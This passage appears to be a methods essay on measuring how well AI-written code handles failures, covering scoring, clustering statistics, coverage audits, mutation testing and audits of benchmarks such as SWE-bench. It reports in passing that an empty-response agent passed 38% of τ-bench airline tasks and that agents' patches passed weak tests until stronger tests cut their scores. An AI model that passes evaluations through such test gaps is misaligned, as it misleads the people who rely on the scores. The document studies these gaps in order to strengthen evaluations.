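Some rows still depend on a business decision. When its database fails, one shop might prefer to refund the customer at once, while another would rather save the sale. If the prompt doesn't specify which to do, the test should accept both.

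### Turning verdicts into scores

The working rate *w* is the share of all a model's attempts that pass the ordinary functional tests, and *f* is the share of those working solutions that also behave correctly under failure. The joint rate, *w* × *f*, is the share of all attempts that do both.

| | Working rate *w* | Correct under failure *f* | Joint rate *w* × *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 45% |
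| Model B | 75% | 64% | 48% |

In an invented example, model A scores 15 points higher than model B on a test-pass benchmark. But out of 100 attempts, A produces 45 programs that both work and handle failures, while B produces 48, so B ranks higher on the joint rate.

Only working solutions count towards *f*, because a program that does nothing would pass a check for double charges. Zhu and colleagues found that τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, gave credit for doing nothing. Some of its airline tasks were deliberately impossible, and an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks.

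On its own, *f* can mislead in another way. If B's working solutions come mostly from the easier tasks, its 64% may reflect those tasks more than how well its code handles failures. Mahmud and colleagues therefore also compared groups of models on only the 17 tasks for which every model had produced working code. The joint rate avoids this problem by counting every attempt, but it doesn't separate ordinary bugs from bad failure handling. A report should give all three numbers.

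The evaluator must also say which failures the tests include and whether a solution has to handle all of them correctly. Under an all-or-nothing rule, adding a failure can lower *f* but never raise it, so two values of *f* are comparable only if the tests used the same failures. Publishing the result for each failure also helps, because charging a customer twice matters more than failing to send an email.

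### Why repeated samples add little

Evaluators often draw several solutions per task, but solutions to the same task tend to succeed or fail together because they share its wording, database layout and pitfalls. In the experiment by Mahmud and colleagues, the percentage of working code that was unsafe ranged from 0% on some tasks to 100% on another.

The within-task correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is the part of the total variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. At 0, solutions to the same task are no more alike than solutions to different tasks, and at 1 they all get the same result. The design effect is the factor by which this clustering inflates the variance of the average score. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard approximation, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish,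 for *m* samples per task. With 24 tasks, 10 samples each and a correlation of 0.5,

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$$

$$\text{effective sample size} = \frac{240}{5.5} \approx 44$$

The 240 solutions carry about as much information as 44 independent ones. For a joint rate of 45%, this widens the 95% margin of error from about ±6 points to about ±15. An experiment of this size could not distinguish model B's 3-point lead from chance.

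Drawing more samples per task hardly helps. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), repeated ratings of one item are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent observations, where ρ is the correlation between ratings. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two per task, or 48 in all. Taking twenty samples per task instead of ten would raise the effective size from 44 to only 46, while adding another 24 tasks would double it.

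A correlation of 0.5 may even be optimistic. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95, with a median of 0.744. At that median, the 240 solutions would give about as much information as 31 independent ones. After allowing for clustering, they could not distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard. They sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model's answers less varied, so other set-ups may give lower correlations. They also scored only functional correctness, and the correlation for failure behaviour could differ.

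The usual remedy is to calculate uncertainty by resampling whole tasks rather than individual solutions. Mahmud and colleagues did this for 2,049 working solutions, 39% of which were unsafe, and got an interval of 29% to 49%. Treating the solutions as independent would have given an interval of about 2 percentage points either way. Resampling is less reliable when there are few groups to draw from. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested it on mathematics problems generated from templates. With only 10 templates, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time. With 20 templates, they did so 93% of the time, which suggests that 24 tasks are just about enough for the method, though still too few to detect small differences.

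Comparing two models is somewhat more precise when both attempt the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the differences between the models' scores on each question, because this cancels out the difficulty they share. In the example above, if the two models' task scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the difference falls from about 21 points to about 15, and Model B's lead is still well within it.

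### Prompts, tools and human baselines

A plain prompt shows what code a user gets if they don't think about failure, while a prompt that asks for robust code shows what the model can do on request. A model may do badly on the first and well on the second, as several did when Mahmud and colleagues asked for crash safety. A comparison between models has to use the same prompt for all of them, and the difference in results between the two prompts is also worth reporting.

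The two prompts should differ as little as possible. Mahmud and colleagues changed one sentence at a time. For a sentence that told the model how its database connection was set up, they also tried a placebo with the same form that named the default setting. This showed whether a model was responding to the information or just to an extra note. Hints about the test can spoil the comparison. The defensive prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* tells the agent that hidden tests probe unusual inputs and lists many to try, so a good score under it is weak evidence of what the agent would do in an ordinary job.

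Tools also change what a score measures. Every solution in *Safe by Accident* was a single answer, written without tools or tests. An agent that can run its code may find and fix more mistakes, but only if its own tests make something fail. *DualGauge* audited 30 failed cases from agents and 30 from single answers. The agents showed the same types of failure because they checked their work against their own tests. An evaluator should therefore report which tools the agent had, how long it could work, and whether it could run the failure tests. If it could, the score measures how well it repairs known failures rather than how well it anticipates them.

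Whether an evaluation needs a human baseline, meaning results from people on the same tasks, depends on the claim. An evaluator doesn't need one to say that half of a model's working programs can charge a customer twice, or that one model does better than another. Mahmud and colleagues left people out for this reason. They wanted to know how far a passing test reflects the code rather than the environment it runs in, so they ran each solution under two database settings.

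A claim that models handle errors worse than programmers do requires comparing code from both. *AIRA* makes such a claim when it says that human developers don't produce quiet failures "at the same rate or in the same form". Li, He and colleagues used existing open-source code as a baseline. This is convenient, but such code may have had years of review and bug fixes that a model's first answer has not.

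*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, asks evaluators to describe the people in a human baseline and their working conditions, or to explain why a human comparison would not be appropriate. The same details matter when comparing AI-written code with programmers' code. An agent with tools can reasonably be compared with a programmer who has a day and a test server, but a single answer from a model should be compared with a programmer's untested first draft, written from the same prompt.

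## Measuring whether existing tests run the error-handling code

AI-written code usually goes into a project that already has tests, and the model may add more. Before writing new failure tests, an evaluator can use standard tools alone to check how much of the error-handling code these tests run.

### Auditing a test suite

The version of `place_order` below has three error handlers. It also takes an order number, which it passes to the payment library as an idempotency key.

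```python
def place_order(customer, amount, order_id, payments, db, mailer):
    try:
        charge = payments.charge(customer.card, amount, key=order_id)
    except CardDeclined:
        return "declined"
    try:
        db.save_order(order_id, customer.id, amount, charge.id)
    except DatabaseError:
        payments.refund(charge.id)
        raise
    try:
        mailer.send(customer.email, "Your order is confirmed")
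    except MailError:
        return "confirmed, but email not sent"
    return "confirmed"
```

The evaluator first lists the handlers and the statements that raise errors. In Python, a search for `except` and `raise` finds most of them. Return-code checks look like any other `if` statement, so someone has to mark them by hand.

Next, the evaluator runs the whole suite with a coverage tool, such as JaCoCo for Java or pytest-cov for Python. If the code is in a package called `shop`, this command runs the tests and prints the numbers of the lines that none of them reached:

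```
pytest --cov=shop --cov-report=term-missing
```

Suppose the suite has two tests, one for a normal order and one for a declined card. The normal order runs eight of the function's 15 lines. The declined card adds two more, `except CardDeclined:` and the `return` below it. Diff coverage is the share of newly added executable lines that at least one test runs:

$$\text{diff coverage} = \frac{\text{covered lines}}{\text{covered lines} + \text{missed lines}} = \frac{10}{10 + 5} \approx 67\%$$

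Calculating the same ratio for each type of line shows where the gaps are.

| Type of line | Covered | Missed | Diff coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal path | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| `except` lines and the code inside them | 2 | 5 | 29% |
| All new lines | 10 | 5 | 67% |

The first line inside a handler shows more safely than the `except` line above it whether the tests ran the handler. Python executes the `except` line to check whether the exception matches, so a coverage tool marks that line as covered even when it doesn't match.

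The last step is to count the tests that expect or cause an error. A test expects an error if it passes only when the code raises one. In Python, such tests usually use `pytest.raises` or `assertRaises`. A test causes an error if it makes an operation fail, for instance by supplying a fake database that raises an exception. A search for `pytest.raises` would miss the declined-card test, which causes an error but doesn't expect one, because `place_order` catches the exception and returns "declined".

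*Reasoning and Improving on Software Resilience against Unanticipated Exceptions* (2014) found that between 4% and 26% of the tests in five Java projects trigger an exception inside the program without expecting one. Many of them may do so only by accident. *Exceptional Behaviors* (Hora and Fraser, 2026) recorded every exception that occurred while the test suites of 25 Python systems ran, including exceptions that the code caught. One function in the Requests library checks whether a piece of text is a valid internet address, and catches an exception if it isn't. The suite triggered that exception twice in the test for invalid addresses and 13 times as a side effect of tests for something else.

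Counting recorded exceptions can also make a test suite look more thorough than it is, because Python programmers often use exceptions for routine work. Hora and Fraser found that one function in Pylint, a tool that checks code for mistakes, raised an exception in all 3,618 of its calls because it uses the exception to end its loop. An evaluator therefore has to check whether an exception signals a failure before counting it as one.

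### Handlers that run without a check

A covered handler may still be wrong. This test makes the database fail:

```python
def test_database_failure():
    payments, mailer = FakePayments(), FakeMailer()
    db = FakeDatabase(fails=True)
    with pytest.raises(DatabaseError):
        place_order(ANNA, 40, "A17", payments, db, mailer)
```

This test runs all three lines of the database handler and raises diff coverage from 67% to 87%, but it checks only that the exception reaches the caller. If the developer had forgotten the refund, the test would still pass, diff coverage would be 86%, and Anna would have paid 40 for nothing. The test needs one more line, `assert payments.total_charged(ANNA.card) == 0`.

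Handlers that swallow errors are especially easy to run without checking what they do, because the exception never reaches the test. For example, a test that places an order and then checks only the database would pass whether or not the email was sent.

Coverage also can't reveal missing handlers, such as the one the new `place_order` still needs for a lost reply from the card processor. Low handler coverage is therefore good evidence that failure paths are untested, but high coverage is only weak evidence that they work.

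### Test coverage in agents' pull requests

In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) did a similar audit of code that agents had submitted to real projects. They started with 1,278 Java and 7,191 Python pull requests from Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin, taken from AIDev, a large public dataset of pull requests by coding agents. They dropped any that changed no Java or Python file, or changed only comments or documentation inside the code, which left 4,882 pull requests (532 in Java and 4,350 in Python).

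Of these, 4,387 changed code outside the test files, and 49.6% of those also added or changed tests. Some of the others had little need for tests. In Java, 37.6% of the pull requests without tests were labelled as documentation. But in Python, the largest group of pull requests without tests (40.5%) added new features.

Measuring coverage required building each project and running its tests, so Dipongkor and colleagues measured it for a smaller group of pull requests. They kept merged pull requests from repositories with at least ten agent pull requests, then dropped the repositories they couldn't build or measure. This left 213 Java pull requests from 10 repositories and 1,664 Python pull requests from 34.

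For each pull request, the researchers ran the full test suite and recorded which of the agent's new lines it executed. If the agent had changed any tests, they reverted those changes and ran the suite again. The difference in coverage between the two runs is what the agent's tests contributed.

| Measure | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| New lines that existing tests ran, all pull requests | 61.5% | 27.0% |
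| Average diff coverage without the agent's tests, where it changed tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Average diff coverage with the agent's tests, same pull requests | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests in which the agent's tests raised coverage | 23 of 64 | 136 of 605 |

In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the agent's new lines. Every existing test can pass after such a change without testing any of it.

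The agents' own tests helped most with new features. They raised average coverage from 39.7% to 87.0% in Java, though across only 17 pull requests, and from 18.3% to 31.3% across 364 in Python. Most pull requests with test changes showed no gain. In Java, existing tests often already covered every new line. In Python, about three-quarters of the pull requests without a gain contained new tests that didn't reach the agent's new code, and Dipongkor and colleagues could not tell why.

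### How to read the miss rates for error handling

Dipongkor and colleagues also sorted the new lines by type and calculated each type's miss rate, the share of its lines that no test ran. The table shows the types that matter most here.

| Type of line | Java lines | Java miss rate | Python lines | Python miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try-catch | 43 | 86.0% | 1,356 | 81.0% |
| Throw or raise | 80 | 67.5% | 536 | 82.3% |
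| Method call | 403 | 36.7% | 4,516 | 73.6% |
| Assignment | 671 | 16.1% | 9,472 | 63.1% |
| Function or class definition | 35 | 22.9% | 3,062 | 54.1% |
| Import | – | – | 2,930 | 58.4% |

They conclude that error handling is the weakest spot in both languages. The gap between error handling and other code is large in Java, but the 86.0% miss rate comes from 43 lines, of which tests missed 37. If the lines were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 93%. The real uncertainty is greater because several lines can come from one pull request. Even so, a miss rate as low as the 36.7% for method calls looks unlikely. The Java projects were also smaller than is typical for the dataset, with a median of 29,000 lines of code against 102,000.

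Python has the opposite problem, with many lines but only a small gap between error-handling and ordinary code. Tests missed most of the agents' Python code whatever its type, including 81.0% of try-catch lines and 73.6% of ordinary method calls.

The last two rows of the table point to one reason. Python executes most import and definition lines as soon as a test loads the file, yet tests missed more than half of both. This suggests that many of the new lines were in files that no test loaded, or that some test suites did not run properly. Both problems would look the same in a coverage report.

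A rough correction is to assume that 54% of every type of line was in files that no test loaded. In the remaining files, tests would then have missed about 59% of try-catch lines and 43% of method calls. The gap grows from 7 percentage points to about 16, so error handling may well be less tested than other Python code in the files that tests reach. This is only an estimate, because error handling may be more common in some files than in others.

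The "try-catch" label also covers less than its name suggests, because Dipongkor and colleagues labelled each line by the innermost piece of syntax around it. A call to `payments.refund()` inside an `except` clause probably counts as a method call, so the try-catch row would then contain mainly the `try` and `except` lines themselves. Since a `try:` line runs on every normal order, the share of Python handlers that no test entered could be higher than 81.0%.

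The study has no matched group of human pull requests, so it can't show that agents test their error handling less than people do. Human test suites have similar gaps. In the systems that Hora and Fraser studied, half of the functions that raised any exception did so in at most 10% of their calls, and they cite earlier work in which tests covered catch blocks in Java libraries less than other code. A fair comparison would use human and agent pull requests from the same projects. *VeeReview* (2026) builds such a matched human group from AIDev, but compares the evidence of testing in pull requests, not whether tests reach the handlers.

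*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also used AIDev, and compared the tests themselves. Agents' test files were more likely than humans' to test a null value (13.4% against 8.3%) or a zero (27.7% against 11.2%). The comparison is rough because the analysis recognised only values written directly into a function call and couldn't interpret the plain `assert` statements that many Python projects use. Trying unusual inputs also covers only part of the failure path. For example, a test that calls `place_order` with an amount of zero doesn't show what the function does when the database is down.

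Codex produced almost three-quarters of the pull requests that Dipongkor and colleagues started with, so their averages mostly describe one agent. Their results are still a good reason to run the same audit on any agent's code, starting with the error handlers.

### What the tests in benchmarks check

An evaluator can audit a benchmark's tests in the same way. In SWE-bench, the tests that decide whether an issue is fixed come from the maintainers' pull request, and the model isn't given them while it works.

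This origin limits what the tests can check. OpenAI observed in its audit of SWE-bench Pro that maintainers' tests are "written to validate a specific change". If an issue asks for a new payment method, the maintainers' tests would probably confirm that a payment goes through, but they might never simulate a declined one. Because the maintainers wrote the tests for their own patch, they designed none for error handlers that appear only in the model's patch.

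OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that engineers had screened for fairness. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the subset and advised other developers to do the same, because of flawed tests and contamination.

To look for flawed tests, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve. They found serious problems with the tests or the description in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). The reviewed tasks were unusually hard, so the share for the whole benchmark could be much lower, but these 82 alone make up about 16% of it. The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.

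The contamination came from training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem description, for some tasks. One of these tasks involved a failure path in Django, a framework for building websites. The login code had to skip its database query when the username was missing. Given a snippet of the description, GPT-5.2 wrote the exact fix, which returns early if the username or password is missing. A passing result on the benchmark therefore doesn't show whether a model remembered such a check or worked it out.

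Because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, the audit was better suited to finding tests that reject good patches. For failure paths, it matters more whether tests accept patches with wrong or missing error handling. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests. In SWE-bench Pro, thin tests were the most common issue human reviewers found, affecting 9.4% of tasks, while OpenAI's own review with AI agents put the share at 4.1%. Neither count separates failure paths from other untested behaviour.

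No one seems to have published a count of failure-path tests in SWE-bench, HumanEval or any other major benchmark. The nearest evidence is a much broader survey of 672 code benchmarks, *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025), which found that 85.0% did not ensure reliable judgement through measures such as checking that their tests had high coverage.

*Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) reports that BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that call many software libraries, has an average of 5.6 tests per task and 99% branch coverage. This means the tests take almost every branch at the code's `if` statements and similar choices. But a benchmark's designers have to measure coverage on a reference solution, since the models haven't written theirs yet. If the reference has no handler for a failed download, the tests can reach 99% without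 a download ever failing. An evaluator has to measure coverage on the model's own solution to learn whether the tests reach the handlers it contains.

The reasons models fail benchmark tasks also hint that the tests rarely make an operation fail. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ran six models on 865 tasks from four benchmarks, including HumanEval and the harder part of BigCodeBench, and examined the 114 tasks that every model failed. They found four causes: mistaking the task for a more familiar problem, a flawed algorithm, a mishandled edge case and wrong formatting. The edge cases were unusual inputs, such as files inside nested folders. None of the four causes was mishandling an operation that fails while the program is running. That could also be because the models handle such failures well.

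### A benchmark with robustness tests

*Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAL-Bench, a benchmark that scores robustness separately. Its 38 tasks come from real Python projects, including the Requests library and a tool for reading PDF files. For each task, the model receives a short description of the application and the names of the modules and packages that the tests will use, and must write the complete application in one attempt.

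Each task has about 11 functional tests and four robustness tests, which try invalid, borderline and unexpected inputs. Pan and colleagues first ran every test on the original project and kept only those it passed. A separate non-functional score combines robustness (16% of the score), maintainability (36%), security, speed, and use of memory and processor time, so the robustness results on their own are more informative than the combined score.

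None of the 16 models passed more than 45% of the functional tests. Robustness scores were higher, averaging 70.9% for the 11 standard models and 64.9% for the five that reason at length before answering. The two scores did not rise together. GPT-4o had the highest robustness score, 84.1%, but passed only 27.5% of the functional tests. Gemini 3 Pro passed the most functional tests, 43.9%, and scored 66.4% on robustness. The newest of these models date from late 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

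A program that gets most of its work wrong can apparently still pass most of the robustness tests. This may be because some of these tests only require the program to reject bad input, and a program that rejects almost everything would pass them. Counting only applications that passed every functional test would avoid this problem, but there were few of them, possibly too few to compare.

The rate of robustness failures among applications that ran is harder to determine. Pan and colleagues studied 446 generated applications and assigned each failed case one main cause. In 17.2% of the failed cases, the application could not be installed or loaded. The other 82.8% failed after that point, but this figure combines applications that did the wrong thing with ones that crashed, hung or ran too slowly. Standard models failed about 29% of the robustness tests on average. The rate among applications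 that ran was probably lower, because an application that won't load presumably fails every test.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 repair its applications using feedback from generated tests. Robustness fell from 77.2% to 63.7%, and the functional score also fell. The experiment covered one model and one round of repair, so it is weak evidence about agents that test and revise their code many times.

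The robustness tests cover only part of the failure path. For `place_order`, such tests would try a negative amount or a missing email address, but they wouldn't take the mail server offline or stop the program after the charge. To check both the robustness tests and the functional tests, Pan and colleagues put two deliberate defects into each of the 38 projects. The functional tests caught all 76 defects, and the robustness tests caught 37.5% of them. Because the functional tests caught every defect, this check can't show whether the robustness tests would catch faults that the functional tests miss.

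## Breaking error handling on purpose to see whether tests notice

The database test in the previous section ran every line of its handler, but it would have passed even if the handler never refunded the customer. Mutation testing finds gaps like this systematically.

### Mutating `place_order`

A tool takes a program that passes all its tests, creates altered copies called mutants by applying rules called mutation operators, and runs the whole test suite on each mutant. The tests kill a mutant if at least one fails on it. If they all pass, the mutant survives, and the tests would miss the same defect in the real program.

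Some mutants survive because the change has no effect on what the program does. No test can kill these equivalent mutants, so the tester removes them before calculating the mutation score:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, so someone usually has to do the laborious work of examining the surviving mutants by hand. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent.

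General-purpose operators make changes such as turning `>` into `>=`. Operators for error handling imitate the mistakes that programmers make with exceptions. Three of them change the database handler in `place_order` like this:

```python
# Original
except DatabaseError:
    payments.refund(charge.id)
    raise

# Exception type replaced
except TimeoutError:
    payments.refund(charge.id)
    raise

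# Raise deleted
except DatabaseError:
    payments.refund(charge.id)

# Error swallowed
except DatabaseError:
    pass
```

A fourth operator deletes the whole handler, along with its `try`, so that the exception goes straight to the caller.

Suppose the function has three tests. One places a normal order, one checks that a declined card returns "declined", and the third is the database test, which checks only that the exception reaches the caller. The four operators produce ten mutants:

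| Operator | Card handler | Database handler | Email handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the handler | Killed | Survives | Survives |
| Replace the exception type | Killed | Survives | Survives |
| Delete the `raise` | – | Killed | – |
| Swallow the error | Killed | Killed | Survives |

Suppose the tool also adds a second `raise` directly after the one in the database handler. Python never reaches the new line, so this eleventh mutant is equivalent. The tests killed five mutants, so the score is 5 / (11 − 1), or 50%. The same three tests run 87% of the function's lines.

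Both surviving mutants in the database column would leave Anna charged for an order that does not exist. If the database test also checks that she has paid nothing, it kills both and raises the score to 70%. The three email mutants survive because no test makes the mail server fail. One new test that makes it fail and expects "confirmed, but email not sent" kills all three.

The score is now 100%, but like coverage, it can't show that the handler for a lost reply is missing, because the operators had nothing there to break. The original four-line `place_order` has no handlers at all, so these operators would produce no mutants and the score would be 0/0. An evaluator should therefore report the number of mutants as well as the score.

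### How well human-written tests do

*Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) provides a baseline for human-written code. Lima, Rocha and colleagues applied seven error-handling operators to 27 Java libraries, 21 of them from the Apache Commons project. The libraries had been in development for at least 11 years, and their test suites passed, so they were probably better tested than most software.

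Java throws exceptions where Python raises them, and Java's `catch` block does the job of Python's `except` clause. A `finally` block runs whether or not an exception occurred, usually to do cleanup such as closing a file. The percentages below combine Lima and colleagues' counts for each library.

| Operator | Mutants | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a `throw` | 6,627 | 71% |
| Delete a `catch` block | 2,519 | 63% |
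| Throw the caught exception again | 2,519 | 64% |
| Delete a `finally` block | 404 | 59% |
| Add a `catch` block that hides every exception | 98 | 80% |
| Move later statements into the `try` block | 84 | 96% |
| Replace the exception type in a `catch` block | 80 | 80% |
| All seven | 12,331 | 68% |

DBCP, a library that manages database connections, accounts for a third of the surviving mutants, and its tests killed only 30% of its mutants. Without DBCP, the overall kill rate would be 75%. The median library's tests killed 78%.

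The tests ran most of the code in `finally` blocks but missed 41% of the mutants in which a whole block was removed. A `finally` block is easy to cover because it runs every time, but its absence is harder to detect because an unclosed connection often has no effect that a short test would detect.

In the median library, tests ran 45% of the instructions in `catch` blocks and 43% of those in `throw` statements, compared with 82% of all instructions. Even so, the tests apparently detected most of the `catch` and `throw` mutants, and Lima and colleagues call the tests surprisingly effective.

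This may be partly because the two measures count different things. Coverage counts instructions, so one long untested handler lowers it a lot, but the same handler adds only a few mutants. Some operators also change code that runs when nothing goes wrong, such as the contents of a `try` block.

Neither reason can explain the results for deleted `throw` statements. A test can't detect the removal of a line it never runs, so the share of these mutants killed should be no higher than the share of `throw` statements the tests run. Functor fits this rule, since its tests ran 23% of the `throw` instructions and killed 22% of the mutants. But BCEL's tests ran 1% and killed 73%. The share killed is higher than the share run in 24 of the 27 libraries.

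The most likely explanation is that many of these mutants did not compile. Java won't compile a method that should return a value if deleting a `throw` leaves a path without a `return`. It can also reject a program that doesn't catch a checked exception. Lima and colleagues don't say how they counted mutants that failed to compile. If they counted a failed build as a kill, the compiler caught some of the mutants that were counted as killed by the tests.

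By a rough calculation that weights each library by its number of `throw` statements, the tests ran about 46% of these statements, so they probably killed less than half of those mutants rather than 71%. Lima and colleagues treat 68% as a lower bound because they left equivalent mutants in the total. But failed builds would inflate the score, so the true figure could be well below 68%. A comparison with AI-written tests should count only mutants that compile.

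### Faulty variants of SWE-bench fixes

Mutation can also show how many faults a benchmark's tests would miss. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROBE and applies it to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. PROBE makes faulty variants of each task's reference patch, which is the developers' own fix, in two ways. It applies 32 fixed operators, including one that changes an exception's type and one that replaces a `raise` with `pass`. It also gives a language model, GPT-5-mini, the issue, the patch and the tests, and asks ten times for a variant that is subtly wrong but likely to pass. Filters then remove duplicates and variants that appear to be equivalent.

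At least one variant survived the original tests in 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). The model produced surviving variants in 380 tasks, while the fixed operators did so in only 50, so the 77% partly reflects a model's ability to find a gap when it can see the tests and try ten times.

Kiele and colleagues measured the effect of showing a model the tests. They asked five models for faulty solutions (mutants) to HumanEval problems, then used a much larger set of tests to confirm which of the mutants that passed the original tests were wrong. When the models saw the original tests, 87.7% of their mutants were real faults that those tests missed. Without the tests, the share was 12.2%, and for mutmut, a tool with fixed operators, it was 4.4%. A tester who wants to find gaps should therefore show the model the tests. But mutants written this way are designed to survive, so their survival rate isn't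 comparable with an ordinary mutation score such as the one for the Java libraries.

The 77% may also include some equivalent variants that the filters missed. The next stage gives a firmer figure. PROBE used the surviving variants to write new tests, keeping a test only if the reference patch passed it and at least one surviving variant failed it. It also rewrote the reference patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables, and discarded any test that the rewritten patch failed. This left 1,014 new tests across 211 tasks, so PROBE demonstrated a gap in the existing tests for 42% of the benchmark's tasks.

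Only 2% of all survivors were classified as changes to error handling. Of the 209 survivors from fixed operators, nine had a changed exception type and none had a swallowed exception. Of the model's 1,915 survivors, 33 changed a `try` or `raise` statement. The tests may be good at catching such faults, or the reference patches may contain few exceptions to alter. Li and colleagues don't report how many mutants each operator created, so the kill rate for error handling is unknown. The 2% could also be too low, since a variant that changed an `if` statement checking for an error would probably count as a changed condition. The 77% is evidence of weak tests in general and does not measure how poorly the benchmark covers failure paths.

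At least one survivor reveals an untested failure path. In a Django task, the fix has to start the PostgreSQL database client as a separate program and pass it the password. The test replaces the client with a fake that always succeeds, so a variant that skipped the error check passed, although in real use it could carry on after the client failed. Li and colleagues examined survivors from 77 tasks and put six of the tasks, including this one, in a group where the tests left out something about the program's environment. The largest group, with 43 tasks, had tests that tried too few inputs.

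### What happened to the agents' scores

A surviving mutant reveals a gap in the tests but doesn't show that any solution is wrong. In the `place_order` example, the function did make the refund, but the survivors showed that no test checked it. Li and colleagues ran the new tests on patches from ten leading agents to find out whether the agents had benefited from such gaps. The agents' scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points, with an average of 6.6. Two authors examined 66 of the 329 newly rejected patches and judged them wrong, although the paper also mentions one ambiguous case.

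Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a larger effect on the same benchmark. Their system first writes tests for code that the reference patch affects, especially lines that no test has run. It then prompts GPT-5 for wrong patches that pass the original tests and writes more tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (19.8%) from 30 leading agents, and the average score fell by 14.6 points.

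Both teams built on an earlier attempt, *UTBoost*, which used a model to write extra tests without mutants to guide it. It looked for cases where an agent's patch and the reference patch behaved differently, so it could find a gap in the tests only if some agent had already submitted a wrong patch that passed them. Across two versions of SWE-bench, it found 345 wrong patches that had counted as correct, some because the benchmark's software had parsed the test logs incorrectly.

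The table compares the percentage of tasks that five agents solved under each set of tests. The UTBoost column comes from a rerun by Li and colleagues.

| Agent | Original tests | With UTBoost | With PROBE | With SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 75.6 | 72.4 | 62.2 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 73.4 | 68.8 | 61.2 |
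| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8 | 74.6 | 69.4 | 63.8 |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 74.6 | 69.0 | 61.8 |

New tests can reject correct patches, so a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 in which some tests required details specific to the reference patch. They corrected those tests before calculating the results above. If they had instead excluded the new tests for those 53 tasks, scores would have fallen by an average of 11.2 points.

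Mutants also accounted for only part of the drop in scores in SWE-ABS. Tests written before any mutants existed lowered the average score by 11.3 points, and tests aimed at mutants lowered it by another 3.3. But the mutants helped find gaps that coverage could not, raising the number of tasks with at least one newly rejected patch from 198 to 251.

Neither team reports how many of the rejected patches mishandled a failing operation. Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of them by cause and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which could include missing error handlers. Most of the rest were mistakes about types or boundary values. The new tests that Li and colleagues examined mostly used more revealing inputs or traced a result through several functions, so an agent's patch could pass them all and still lose data when a disk fills up.

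### Mutating code to grade tests that models write

Agents increasingly write the tests as well as the code, and mutation is one way to grade those tests. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 test-writing tasks in real codebases. The benchmark runs the agent's tests on the working code, where they should pass, and then on a version with the relevant code replaced by a stub that does nothing, where they should fail. A language model also checks the tests against a list of required cases written by experienced engineers. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, passed 44% of the tasks.

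Agents' tests sometimes missed even a stub that does nothing, which is an easy mutant to kill. In one task, the function processed incoming email in a document manager, and the stub returned 0. GPT-5.4 tested a mailbox where every message had already been read. It asserted that the function returned 0, made no changes and left two messages in the mailbox, all of which the stub also did. The engineers' solution used unread messages and messages due for deletion, so the working function had to change something.

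Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found that tests failing the mutation check covered a lot of code but made weak assertions, and mostly exercised normal cases. Agents checked what a function should do, but rarely what it should not do or should leave unchanged. Testing failure paths depends heavily on the checks they rarely made, as the missing refund showed.

The models in this comparison date from early 2026 or earlier, and later ones may write better tests. Over eight months, each new version of Anthropic's Claude Opus did better than the last on a sample of 30 test-writing tasks.

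A more basic problem arises when a model writes tests for code that is already wrong. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected faulty solutions to Python tasks from five models and had a model write tests for them. In their terms, a test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, and detects the fault only if one of its assertions then fails.

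On average, the test suites triggered about a third of the faults but detected only 1–2% of them. The model had seen the faulty code, and its assertions often described what the code did rather than what the task required. If `place_order` omits the refund, for example, a model might write a test that makes the database fail and then asserts that Anna has paid 40. That test would pass, and it would fail if someone later fixed the bug.

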